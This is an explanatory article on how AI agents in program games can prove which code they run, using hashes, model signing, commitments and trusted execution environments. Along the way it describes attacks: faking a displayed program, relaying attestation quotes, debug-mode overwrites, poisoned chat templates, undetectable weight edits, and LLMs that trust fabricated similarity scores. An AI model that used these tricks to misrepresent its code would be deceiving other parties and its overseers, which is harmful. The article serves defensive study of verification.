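# Remote attestation and cryptographic commitment as evidence of the code an agent runs

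## What it takes to prove which program is playing

Remote attestation is a computer security procedure in which a distant party checks a report, signed by a machine's hardware, of the software the machine has loaded. Cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of data in advance without revealing it, so that its owner cannot swap it later. Both matter to game theory because, unlike a human player, a software player such as an AI agent has code that another player can, at least in principle, read before the game begins. An agent that could prove its own code to a stranger could make its cooperation depend on the stranger's program, whereas people have to rely on reputation and promises.

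Researchers mostly study the question with the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. Alice and Bob simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The table lists Alice's payoff first and uses the numbers that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) call the traditional set in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

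Alice gains by defecting whatever Bob does. If he cooperates, she gets 5 instead of 3, and if he defects, she gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, even though each would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated.

### Games between programs

In a *program game*, each of two players submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's text as input, and its output is its player's move. An agent's *principal* is the person or organization that deploys it and gains or loses by its moves. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, which here is the program. An *instance* is one running copy of the program, with its own inputs, memory and keys.

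The simplest program that produces cooperation in this setting comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot. If Alice and Bob both submit it, the texts match, so both copies cooperate and each principal gets 3. If Bob submits any other program, its text differs, so Alice's copy defects and Bob gets 1 if his program defects or 0 if it cooperates. The same holds for Alice, so neither can gain by switching. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the program game, although it is not an equilibrium of the underlying game.

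The programs compare only their text, so neither has to run the other, which avoids a regress in which each waits for the other. But the match must be exact, so if one copy has an extra space, both players end up with 1. Other programs don't need an exact match. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs about one that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. With a large enough search budget, two copies of it cooperate, and no opponent can exploit it. It still needs the opponent's true text. Mutual defection also remains possible, because two programs that ignore their input and defect are in equilibrium too.

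The idea applies well beyond this game. A player's security level is the payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the other player does; in the table above it is 1. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least her security level, provided that any randomizing the players do is independent. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues removed this condition for two-player games in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010). In one of their examples, two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2; if only one fights, he gets 10 and the other gets 0; if neither fights, both get 0. Using a shared coin toss to decide which player fights gives each an average of 5, whereas players who randomize separately cannot both average more than 3.125.

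To get the shared coin toss without a referee, each player in the construction submits a recipe for the lottery, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the recipes match, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers determines the outcome. If they differ, both players use their fallback moves, which each chooses to hold the other to the security level. If a player draws his number uniformly, the fractional part of the sum is also uniform whatever number the other submits, so neither can bias the lottery. This works only if neither player sees the other's number before choosing.

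Their model also rules out promises that depend on the opponent's move. A device must respond to the opponent's device instead, because promises that depend on moves can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises.

### Seeing only a degree of likeness

Reading the other player's whole program is demanding when the program is a neural network, because at least one network would have to take in another as large as itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) models policies that observe only a number measuring how different they are from each other. *Similarity-based cooperation* means cooperating when the other player's policy looks close enough to one's own. The simplest such policy cooperates if the observed difference is at most a threshold θ and defects otherwise.

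In their worked example, the observed difference is |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z, where Z is noise that each policy draws separately and uniformly between 0 and 1. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds the threshold, so both policies always cooperate. If Bob lowers his threshold by a small amount δ, Alice's policy observes δ + Z and cooperates with probability 1 − δ. Bob's policy also observes δ plus its own noise, but its threshold is 1 − δ, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2δ and defects about twice as often as Alice's.

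Whether Bob gains from this depends on the temptation, the payoff to a lone defector. Oesterheld and colleagues use a dilemma in which the temptation is 4 and mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Bob's expected payoff then drops to 3 − δ, and the equilibrium holds. With a temptation of 5, his expected payoff becomes 3 + δ − 2δ², which is above 3 for every cut smaller than one half, so the equilibrium fails. The highest threshold the two can then share in equilibrium is 2/3, at which each cooperates two thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of about 2.56. Full cooperation becomes an equilibrium again if the measure is exact, with a difference of 0 between identical policies and 1 between all others, because any departure from the common policy then triggers certain defection, as with CliqueBot.

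### What the models take for granted

All these results require that the observed program, or the policy behind the observed number, is the one that plays. This requirement is easy to miss because it is built into the models. In Tennenholtz's model, principals give their programs to a shared computer that both compares and runs them. Oesterheld and colleagues stipulate that the information about similarity is credible, for example because a mediator supplies it or because the agents can see that their policies came from the same code base.

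Two agents that meet over a network do not share such a machine. Suppose Bob sends Alice the text of CliqueBot but runs a program that always defects on his own server. Alice's copy of CliqueBot finds that the text matches its own and cooperates, so Bob gets 5 and Alice gets 0.

Alice can work this out beforehand, so cooperation breaks down even if only Bob can secretly swap programs. Her program responds to the one Bob displays, so his hidden choice never changes her move. Whatever he displays, defecting earns him 2 more if she cooperates and 1 more if she defects. He will therefore defect, her best reply is to defect as well, and each gets 1.

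Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version. They say a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program he might submit and anything it might observe, he can substitute a program that looks the same to his opponent and plays whatever move he likes. When both players can do this, the program game has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes as the original game. Economists had earlier disagreed about a related problem, in which players use delegates whose instructions the other side cannot see. As Kalai and colleagues recount, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that unobserved delegation could not really change the equilibrium of a game, and Fershtman and Kalai replied in 1993 that under a stricter notion of equilibrium it could change payoffs drastically. Duclaux and colleagues' 2026 theorem reaches a conclusion similar to Katz and Shapiro's for programs that both players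 can swap unseen.

Present language models do not reliably guard against this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. For five of the nine, the researchers also varied the stated source of the score. In some runs it was a comparison of random die rolls or coin tosses, which carries no information about how an opponent plays, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to those scores too. Each condition had only ten samples, so the rates are rough. Against agents like these, Bob would not need to fake a program, since he could make up a similarity score instead.

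### Hashes, signatures, commitments and trusted hardware

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any practical size into 256 bits (32 bytes). The same file always gives the same hash, and finding two files with the same hash is infeasible. Alice and Bob can therefore compare 32 bytes instead of two sets of model weights that may fill hundreds of gigabytes. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash, so the comparison shows whether the files are the same but not how close they are. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that even a difference signal with just two values can support every outcome that gives both players at least their security levels.

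A *digital signature* lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this message. The check doesn't show whether the message is true. Bob can sign "I am running CliqueBot" even if he is running a different program.

A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a secret (binding) without revealing it (hiding). A common method is to hash the secret together with a long random number, publish the hash, and later reveal both inputs so that anyone can recompute it. The lottery of Kalai and colleagues needs something like this, because a player who saw the other's number first could choose the outcome. They mention sealed envelopes and a cryptographic substitute, in which a player openly submits a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can tell which, and the player can prove it later by revealing the factors.

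A cryptographic commitment binds a player only to a piece of data, not to a course of action as a commitment does in game theory. Bob can therefore commit to the text of CliqueBot, open the commitment honestly, and run a different program.

A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can report what was loaded. The isolated program or virtual machine is called the *enclave*. When it loads, the hardware records a hash of its code and initial data, called the *measurement*. The hardware then issues a *quote*, which is a signed report containing the measurement and some data the enclave supplies. Remote attestation is Alice's check of this quote. Unlike a hash, a signature or a commitment alone, it gives her evidence about what a machine has loaded, but she has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer instead of Bob.

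### Four claims that evidence might support

A question on the forum LessWrong, *How could AIs see each other's source code*, states the practical difficulty plainly. Sending a link to a code repository is easy; the asker wanted to know what would convince an AI that this code is what the other AI is running. One reply suggested attaching a debugger or a probe to the other machine's processor. Few principals would let a stranger do that, so the evidence usually has to travel over a network, and it can support any of four claims:

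1. This file exists and is fixed.
2. This file is what ran.
3. What ran will behave in a certain way.
4. That behavior decides the outcome for the principal.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. A signed hash of a file that Alice can inspect supports the claim that the file exists and is fixed, so Bob cannot later pretend he meant another file. When Bob took 5 and left her with 0, the file he showed her was genuine. The hash alone doesn't help Alice in the game because it doesn't show that the file is the program playing.

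To show that the file is what ran, Bob needs a quote from a TEE, a mathematical proof that the output came from the program, or someone to rerun the program and compare results. The evidence must also cover the right instance at the right time. The LessWrong question distinguishes what a system is running now from what it will run later. If a principal can update his agent between the check and the move, the other side may act on evidence about a program that has since been replaced.

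Anyone can tell what CliqueBot will do by reading one line of its code. If Alice's opponent runs an exact copy of her program, she can study her own, although the two copies still receive different inputs, and Tennenholtz notes that the same text may execute differently for different players. Unfamiliar programs are harder to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the Python source of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers masked the class names and 84% when they scrambled every identifier. Newer models may well do better. But these programs were ordinary code written by people, and a policy made of billions of network weights has no comparable code to read.

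The payoffs belong to Alice and Bob, not their agents. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. If both hire flexible lawyers, the couple cooperates, and neither spouse gains by switching to a tough one. This works because the lawyers' moves settle the case. If one spouse could reopen the settlement next month, the other would learn very little from knowing which lawyer had been hired. Likewise, the other side learns little from an agent's attestation if the agent's principal can strike a side deal after it moves.

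## What a signed hash of model weights proves

Suppose Bob's agent is a neural network and he wants to show Alice which one. The simplest evidence he can offer is a signed hash of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Some large developers already publish such hashes with their models.

### From weights to a signed root

Bob first serializes the weights, meaning he writes them to a file in a fixed order and number format. The hash is computed from the file's bytes, so the same weights in another order or format would give a different hash.

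He could then hash the file from start to end. But each step of an ordinary hash needs the result of the step before, so a machine can't split the work among many processors. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds. Some models are far larger. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives a range of model sizes from under a gigabyte to over a terabyte.

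A *Merkle tree* removes the bottleneck. Bob cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the *root*, remains. Graphics processors can hash thousands of blocks at once. Gan and Ghodsi's system checked models up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor.

Take a file of four blocks, and write H(x | y) for the hash of x followed by y. The tree is:

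- L1 = H(block 1), L2 = H(block 2), L3 = H(block 3), L4 = H(block 4)
- M1 = H(L1 | L2), M2 = H(L3 | L4)
- root = H(M1 | M2)

Bob signs the root with his private key and publishes the root and the signature. If Alice wants to check only block 3, Bob sends her the block and two hashes, L4 and M1. She hashes the block to get L3, combines it with L4 to get M2, combines M1 with M2, and compares the result with the signed root. Bob could pass off an altered block only by finding two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along that path, which is infeasible.

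The number of hashes Alice needs grows very slowly with the size of the file. A 128-gibibyte file split into one-mebibyte blocks has 131,072 (2¹⁷) blocks, so she needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

### One changed bit

In ASCII, the letters "a" and "c" differ by a single bit. The SHA-256 hash of "a" begins ca978112 and that of "c" begins 2e7d2c03, and the remaining digits are just as unrelated. On average, flipping one input bit changes half of the 256 output bits.

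If Bob flips one bit in block 3 of his file, this changes L3, M2 and the root but leaves L1, L2, L4 and M1 the same. Someone with both trees could therefore tell which blocks differ. The number of matching blocks is still a poor measure of similarity, because a training step that makes a small change to every weight changes every block.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) shows how poorly hashes can reflect how similar two models are. Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-parameter model twice with the same recipe, changing only a compiler setting that affects rounding. About 0.22% of the weights differed. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 for one version and 10.744 for the other, a difference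 they could not distinguish from zero, but the two files had unrelated hashes. In two other models, a rebuild on a different type of processor differed from the published file only in how it encoded blocks of zeros, so even numerically identical weights had different hashes.

Two copies of CliqueBot that compared such hashes would defect against each other, even though their principals had deployed for practical purposes the same model. A hash comparison can therefore reject an equivalent model, but it will not accept one that isn't equivalent.

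Measuring the distance between the weights would not fully solve this. Liu and Tsai also edited the numbers that represent a single word, keeping every change below a tenth of the standard deviation of the weights around it. The edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the edit. If Alice still wants to know how similar two committed policies are, Bob could offer her a proof of the distance between them.

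### Keeping the file secret

Bob may want to commit to a model without revealing it. A plain hash hides the file only if nobody can guess the file. If Bob uses an unmodified open model, Alice can download the few hundred most popular ones, hash each, and look for a match. A system prompt copied from a known template is even easier to find. This works even when the hash function is secure, because Alice only hashes candidates and never has to work backwards from Bob's hash.

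Merkle trees can leak in the same way. When Bob lets Alice check block 3, he gives her L4, which is a plain hash of block 4. If block 4 is a short instruction that she can guess, she can confirm her guess.

Hashing each block together with its own long random number prevents this. Another method is the *Pedersen commitment*, which has an algebraic structure that later proofs can use. It needs a mathematical group of large prime order q, in which elements multiply and their powers repeat after q steps, and two public elements of that group, g and h. To commit to a number m, Bob draws r at random from 0 to q − 1 and publishes

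C = gᵐhʳ.

To open the commitment, he reveals m and r, and Alice recomputes C.

The commitment is hiding because C fits every possible message equally well. h is a power of g, say gˣ, so C equals g raised to m + xr. For any other message m′, exactly one r′ gives the same C, namely r′ = r + (m − m′)/x modulo q. Because Bob drew r uniformly, Alice could not learn from C which message he chose, even with unlimited computing power.

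A toy example uses multiplication modulo 23 with g = 2 and h = 8. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so q = 11. If Bob commits to m = 5 with r = 4, he gets C = 2⁵ × 8⁴ = 18. But m = 1 with r = 9 also gives 18, and each of the other nine messages has its own r that gives 18.

The commitment is binding because Bob can't find a second opening unless he knows x. With two openings, he could calculate x = (m − m′)/(r′ − r) modulo q. In the toy example this is 4/5 modulo 11, which is 3, and 8 = 2³. In a group of realistic size, finding x is the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to solve in practice with ordinary computers. Bob must therefore not choose h himself, because he could compute it from an x he already knows. Designers usually derive h from a hash of some public text so that nobody knows x.

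A Pedersen commitment can hold only a number smaller than q, which is typically about 256 bits long. Bob can therefore commit either to the hash of his model or to the weights themselves, spread over many commitments. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their messages, which makes it easier to prove statements about the weights while keeping them secret.

### Model signing in practice

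Hash-and-sign schemes for models became standard tools in 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software that April (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June it formalized the signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). An OMS signature covers a *manifest*, which lists every file in a bundle with its hash. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets.

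The software signs this flat list and does not need a Merkle tree. It can hash whole files or pieces of files, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). A verifier checks the signature on the list, hashes the files again, and compares the new hashes with those in the list. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an AI security industry coalition, suggests the signer could also compute a root hash so other documents can refer to the whole model by one value.

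How much a signature proves depends on how reliably its key is linked to a person. Sigstore, the signing system that OpenSSF recommends, replaces long-lived keys with certificates that last just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training software logs in under a developer's or a workload's identity, obtains a certificate tied to that identity, and signs the model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log where people can add entries but not remove them. A company that watches the log can notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

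Adoption of model signing has grown but is far from universal. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and Cohere have also adopted model signing. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast from July, project lead Mihai Maruseac described plans to sign datasets and the instruction files that agents use. He also wants one file to hold all the signed claims about a model. A proposed format puts each claim on its own line, but he pointed out that somebody could delete a line. This would matter to Alice because Bob could remove the one claim that counts against him.

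### What Alice learns from a valid signature

CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process produced it from these inputs) and properties (it reached this score on a test). Each claim holds "as attested by identity A". Anyone who verifies the signature knows who vouched for the model file and that nobody has changed it since, but must trust the signer's honesty about its origin and test score.

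The person who signs a file may not have made it. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, that automatically signs each model under the uploader's identity. If Carol downloaded Bob's model and uploaded a copy, the prototype would sign the copy in her name, and the signature would be valid.

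None of this shows that Bob is using the file to play the game. Anyone can copy and display a published hash and its signature, even if they have never had the file. If Alice has the file, she can check that Bob isn't merely copying the hash by sending him a fresh random number and asking for the hash of that number followed by the entire file. He can answer only if he has the file or gets help from someone who does. But he could keep the file on a disk to answer her challenge and use a different program to play.

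Even if Bob runs the signed file, he may not run it alone. He could pass its output to a second program that replaces "cooperate" with "defect", or start ten copies and send only the answer he likes best. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif describes a similar limit in current tools. Sigstore signs stored model files, but Sharif claims that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data. Measurement by trusted hardware is one attempt to address this limit.

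### The signed weights may not be the weights that run

Developers usually sign the full-precision weights, but many people run a quantized version that someone else made. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Of the 198 that contained suitable files, 148 made the source weights and any calibration data obtainable, under a generous rule. None recorded the compiler, processor type and rounding settings of the build, and GGUF has no field for them. A third party therefore could not rebuild any of the files from recorded information alone and confirm that the bytes matched.

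The missing information is often small. When the researchers tried to rebuild 23 quantized versions of one model using only the type named on the model's page, they matched none, but they matched all 23 after adding the precise number format of each group of weights. In a broader trial on one type of processor, they matched seven of eight files using these formats and the right rounding setting. The eighth came from an older release whose build environment they couldn't reconstruct.

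Recomputing the calibration data, the statistics that tell the quantizer which weights matter most, did not reproduce the original. The recomputation used the same text and the same weights, but none of the 186 entries came out identical, and quantizing with the recomputed data changed 141 of the model's 335 groups of weights. A signer therefore has to publish the calibration file itself and include its hash.

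Rebuilding only a random sample of blocks would save Alice effort, but she may miss a change that affects few blocks. Liu and Tsai give the standard bound. If m of N blocks are altered and she checks k, she catches the change with probability at most km/N. If one block among 131,072 is altered and she checks 1,000, her chance of catching it is below 1%.

### A manifest for a whole agent

Two agents with identical weights can play opposite moves if one is instructed to cooperate in its system prompt and the other to defect. A chat template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the model's input, can have a similar effect. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates added or changed after the publisher has signed the weights. Signing the entire bundle, including the template, and checking it when the model runs would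 stop the attack, but open model hubs rarely do this.

OMS can already cover any collection of files, so the main obstacle is deciding what belongs on the list of files to sign. For an agent that plays a game, the list would include at least the following.

| Part of the agent | What the manifest should fix |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the file that actually runs, plus the source weights, recipe, calibration data and build settings behind it |
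| Tokenizer and chat template | Hashes of the files that turn text into the model's input |
| Numerical precision | Number formats, software libraries and processor type used when the model runs |
| Instructions and memory | System prompt, stored notes and any earlier conversation |
| Sampling | Temperature and other settings, and the source of random numbers |
| Tools | Version, permissions and address of each tool the agent can call |
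| Surrounding software | The code that calls the model and turns its text into a move |
| Updates | Who may change any of these parts, and when |

Bob may not want to reveal every entry. He can hash each one with its own random number, put the results into a Merkle tree, and sign the root. He can then show Alice the chat template and the code that turns text into a move while keeping his system prompt secret. The signed root prevents him from changing the prompt unnoticed. But if the hidden prompt contains an instruction to defect, the entries Alice has seen are of little use to her.

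Some entries cannot be hashed. If the agent can search the web or call another company's model, Bob can commit to the address it contacts but not to the answer it receives. The same problem arises when the agent can ask Bob for advice before it moves.

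## How a trusted execution environment attests to running code

Even with a signed hash, Bob can play with a different program because he controls the machine. A trusted execution environment removes part of that control, because the hardware measures the program and signs the quote with a key Bob can't read.

### One attestation from start to finish

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard roles. The *attester*, here Bob's server, produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* checks the evidence, and the *relying party*, here Alice, acts on the result. Alice can be her own verifier or use a service. An *endorser*, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the key that signs the evidence. A *reference value provider* supplies the measurements that the verifier should accept.

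Suppose Bob wants to prove that his server runs CliqueBot.

1. Bob's operating system asks the processor to create an enclave and copies CliqueBot into it. The processor then keeps all other software on the machine, including Bob's operating system, out of the enclave's memory.
2. The hardware measures everything that goes in. In simplified form, it starts from a fixed value M₀ and computes Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ | cᵢ) for each piece cᵢ of code or data. The last value is the measurement. Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, changes the measurement.
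3. CliqueBot starts and generates a key pair. The private key never leaves the enclave.
4. Alice sends a *nonce*, a random number that she has never used before.
5. CliqueBot asks for a quote and supplies H(public key | nonce) as its own data. The hardware signs this hash together with the measurement, the firmware version and the enclave's settings.
6. Alice checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the manufacturer's root key, which she already has. She also checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of the certificates.
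7. She compares the measurement with the reference value for CliqueBot and recomputes the hash of the public key and the nonce.
8. She uses the public key to open an encrypted channel to the enclave, and the two agents play.

The certificates stop Bob from signing a fake quote with his own key, and the nonce stops him from replaying an old quote. But the nonce only shows that the hardware signed the quote after Alice chose the nonce, while the measurement dates from when the program loaded. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can also change immediately after it produces evidence, so a freshness check can limit how out of date the evidence is but can't guarantee that it is current. Timestamps are often no better, because many TEEs lack a trustworthy clock.

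Alice also has to check the settings in the quote. All the main server TEEs have a debug mode in which the machine's owner can read and change the protected memory. In Intel's SGX, the measurement is the same whether debug mode is on or off. If Alice checked only the measurement, Bob could load a genuine CliqueBot in debug mode and then overwrite it.

If Bob plays many opponents, he may not want to repeat the whole procedure with each. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "passport" arrangement, in which Bob sends his evidence to a verifier once and shows the signed result to every opponent. In their "background-check" arrangement, Alice receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier she has chosen. The passport arrangement takes less work, but Alice must accept Bob's choice of verifier and a result that may be old.

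### What each type of hardware measures

Intel SGX protects part of a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

| | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected unit | Part of one program | Virtual machine | Virtual machine |
| Measured at launch | Contents, position and permissions of the pages loaded into the enclave | Initial memory, usually just the virtual machine's firmware | Initial memory and processor state, usually the firmware and sometimes hashes of the operating system's kernel and its settings |
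| Measured later | Nothing | Whatever software adds to four special registers | Nothing, unless software keeps its own record |
| Signs the quote | An enclave supplied by Intel | An enclave supplied by Intel | Firmware on AMD's security processor |

SGX gives Alice the least code to inspect. If the enclave contains only CliqueBot and its libraries, she has to read only those. But large language models don't fit this design well. *OTRO* (2026) explains that paging overheads limit the useful size of an SGX enclave, whereas a protected virtual machine can use several terabytes of memory. Early TEEs also needed purpose-built software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, while a protected virtual machine can run ordinary applications.

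The price is a much longer list of things to check. Two TDX machines with the same launch measurement may run entirely different agents, because that measurement usually stops at the firmware. The rest comes from a chain in which the firmware hashes the kernel before starting it, the kernel or its tools hash the next program, and so on. Each hash x goes into a register R by the rule

R_new = H(R_old | x).

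Software can extend a register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. Bob sends Alice a log of all the hashes, she replays them in order, and the result must match the register in the quote. If any program in the chain starts another without measuring it, the log is incomplete and Alice can't tell. She therefore needs to know what every program in the chain does, starting with the firmware.

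### Adding a graphics processor

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are outside the CPU's protected memory. NVIDIA's GPUs have offered a confidential mode since the Hopper generation. NVIDIA doesn't publish a full specification, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the mode works on an H100 from the GPU's intercepted communications and NVIDIA's patents.

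The mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the host's CPU. NVIDIA's driver runs inside that virtual machine and establishes a shared secret with the GPU. The driver and the GPU derive session keys from the secret to protect data passing between the CPU and GPU, which Bob could otherwise read or alter. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacturing, and the GPU signs its own attestation report with a key that descends from it.

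According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU's attestation report lets a relying party verify that the device is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper GPU in confidential mode. Alice can't learn anything about the model from this report, so she has to reason from the CPU's quote, which identifies the software in the virtual machine. If that software checks the GPU's report before it sends any weights, and sends them only over the session it has just set up, the model runs on a genuine GPU.

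She could ask for the GPU's report and check it herself, but Bob could give her one from a GPU in another machine. It is safer for the measured software to check the GPU it is connected to. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and passes it on.

Most of the GPU's part of this system is closed. Gu and colleagues could not inspect the firmware, so they inferred what several components do from those components' messages. Alice can check that NVIDIA signed the firmware, but she can't read it.

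### Weights that load after launch

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each fills 140 gigabytes, far too much to put in the image that the hardware measures at launch. Bob therefore launches a small program, the loader, that reads the weights from disk and hashes them. Let W be the root of the Merkle tree over the weight file. The loader can tie W to the quote in several ways:

- Bob writes W into the launch image, and the loader stops if the file on disk has a different root. The launch measurement then fixes the weights too, but every new model needs a new measurement.
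- On TDX, the loader adds W to one of the extendable registers. The launch measurement stays the same for every model, and Alice reads W from the log.
- The loader includes W in the data it supplies for the quote, so that the signed field becomes H(public key | nonce | W). This works on all three types of hardware.

Each method depends on the loader, so Alice must read its code or rely on someone who has. An easily missed mistake is for the loader to hash the file on disk and then read the disk again to fill the GPU. Bob's operating system can then supply the expected weights for the first read and different ones for the second. A correct loader copies each block into protected memory, hashes that copy, and sends the same copy to the GPU. It must handle the system prompt, the chat template and the other files in the agent's manifest the same way.

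Owners who want to keep a model secret also encrypt its weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes weights that their publisher encrypts and signs, so that they can't be used until they reach an attested TEE. This keeps the model secret from the server's operator, but Alice still can't tell which model she is using unless the measured software also reports the weights' hash.

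### A quote from somebody else's machine

Suppose Bob owns two servers. The first runs CliqueBot in an enclave. The second is an ordinary machine running a program that always defects. Alice connects to the second server and sends her nonce. The second server forwards the nonce to the first, receives a genuine quote, and passes that quote to Alice. The signature, certificates, measurement and nonce are all correct, but the second server then defects.

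Parno's 2008 paper *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* described this relay and called it the cuckoo attack. His example involves a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip found in many computers. A user wants to know whether the computer in front of her is safe, but malware on it forwards her questions to a TPM in the attacker's own machine. The TPM's certificate shows that the answers come from some genuine TPM, but she cannot tell that it isn't hers.

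Parno found that cutting the computer's network connection would not help, because an attacker who holds a TPM can extract its key and give it to the malware, which can then answer without a network. He also considered requiring answers faster than a distant machine could give them. But TPMs took half a second or more to sign, and light can circle the earth about four times in half a second, so a time limit would not rule out a distant machine.

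Alice can solve this problem with *channel binding*, which uses the key pair from step 3. The public key is in the quote, and the private key exists only inside the enclave. If Alice encrypts her messages to the public key and accepts only replies that come through the resulting channel, Bob's second server can relay messages but can't read or change them, so she is playing against CliqueBot.

Channel binding covers only messages sent through the channel. If the rules of the game let Bob enter his move on an ordinary web page, he can show Alice a genuine enclave and then type "defect" himself. The enclave therefore has to send the move through the channel or sign it with its own key.

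Most implementations combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) put the SGX evidence into the server's TLS certificate so that Alice could check both together. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that a valid TLS identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

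CoCoS, a confidential computing system for AI that runs on both TDX and SEV-SNP, bound its attestation evidence to a temporary key used in the TLS handshake, but not to the resulting channel. An attacker who obtained the key could therefore relay the connection, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026). *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, argues that the problem is more general and that attestation during the handshake may not be enough by itself to protect the application's messages. An August version of the draft lists the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10, above every rated hardware attack in its comparison, and calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing.

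Sakurai (2026) is less worried in *TEE Anchor*, arguing that if the quote covers the server's certificate, an attacker must first extract a private key from the enclave or the hardware. He attributes such leaks mainly to physical attacks, but leaves bugs in the program inside the enclave out of his analysis, and these could also leak a key. How serious the problem is for Alice depends largely on how well she knows that program.

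### What channel binding leaves open about location

Even with a perfect channel, Alice can't tell where the enclave is or who has access to the machine. Location matters because a person with physical access to a server may be able to extract its keys. It also matters when Bob runs several copies of the same program. Sakurai describes diversion attacks, in which somebody silently redirects a connection from one instance to another with the same measurement on a different machine.

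*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) recounts a distinction between checking that a genuine security module exists and checking that it resides in a particular device. Ordinary attestation checks that the module exists. *PRA-TLS* (2026) adds a check of location in a particular device for a system whose evidence comes from a separate program on the server. A TEE running alongside that program encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key that only TEEs on the same machine can derive. If the evidence came from another machine, the application's TEE can't recover the nonce and rejects the evidence. A successful check shows that the program and the application's TEE are on the same machine, but not where that machine is.

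Alice can use the unique identifier in current server processors to learn who manages a machine. In Sakurai's scheme, an organization signs a certificate for the identifier of each processor it operates, and Alice checks that the identifier associated with the quote matches one of these certificates. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips. Another proposal ties the enclave to a TPM that the data center's operator has certified. However, Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM to respond, compared with less than 10 milliseconds for each operation in his prototype.

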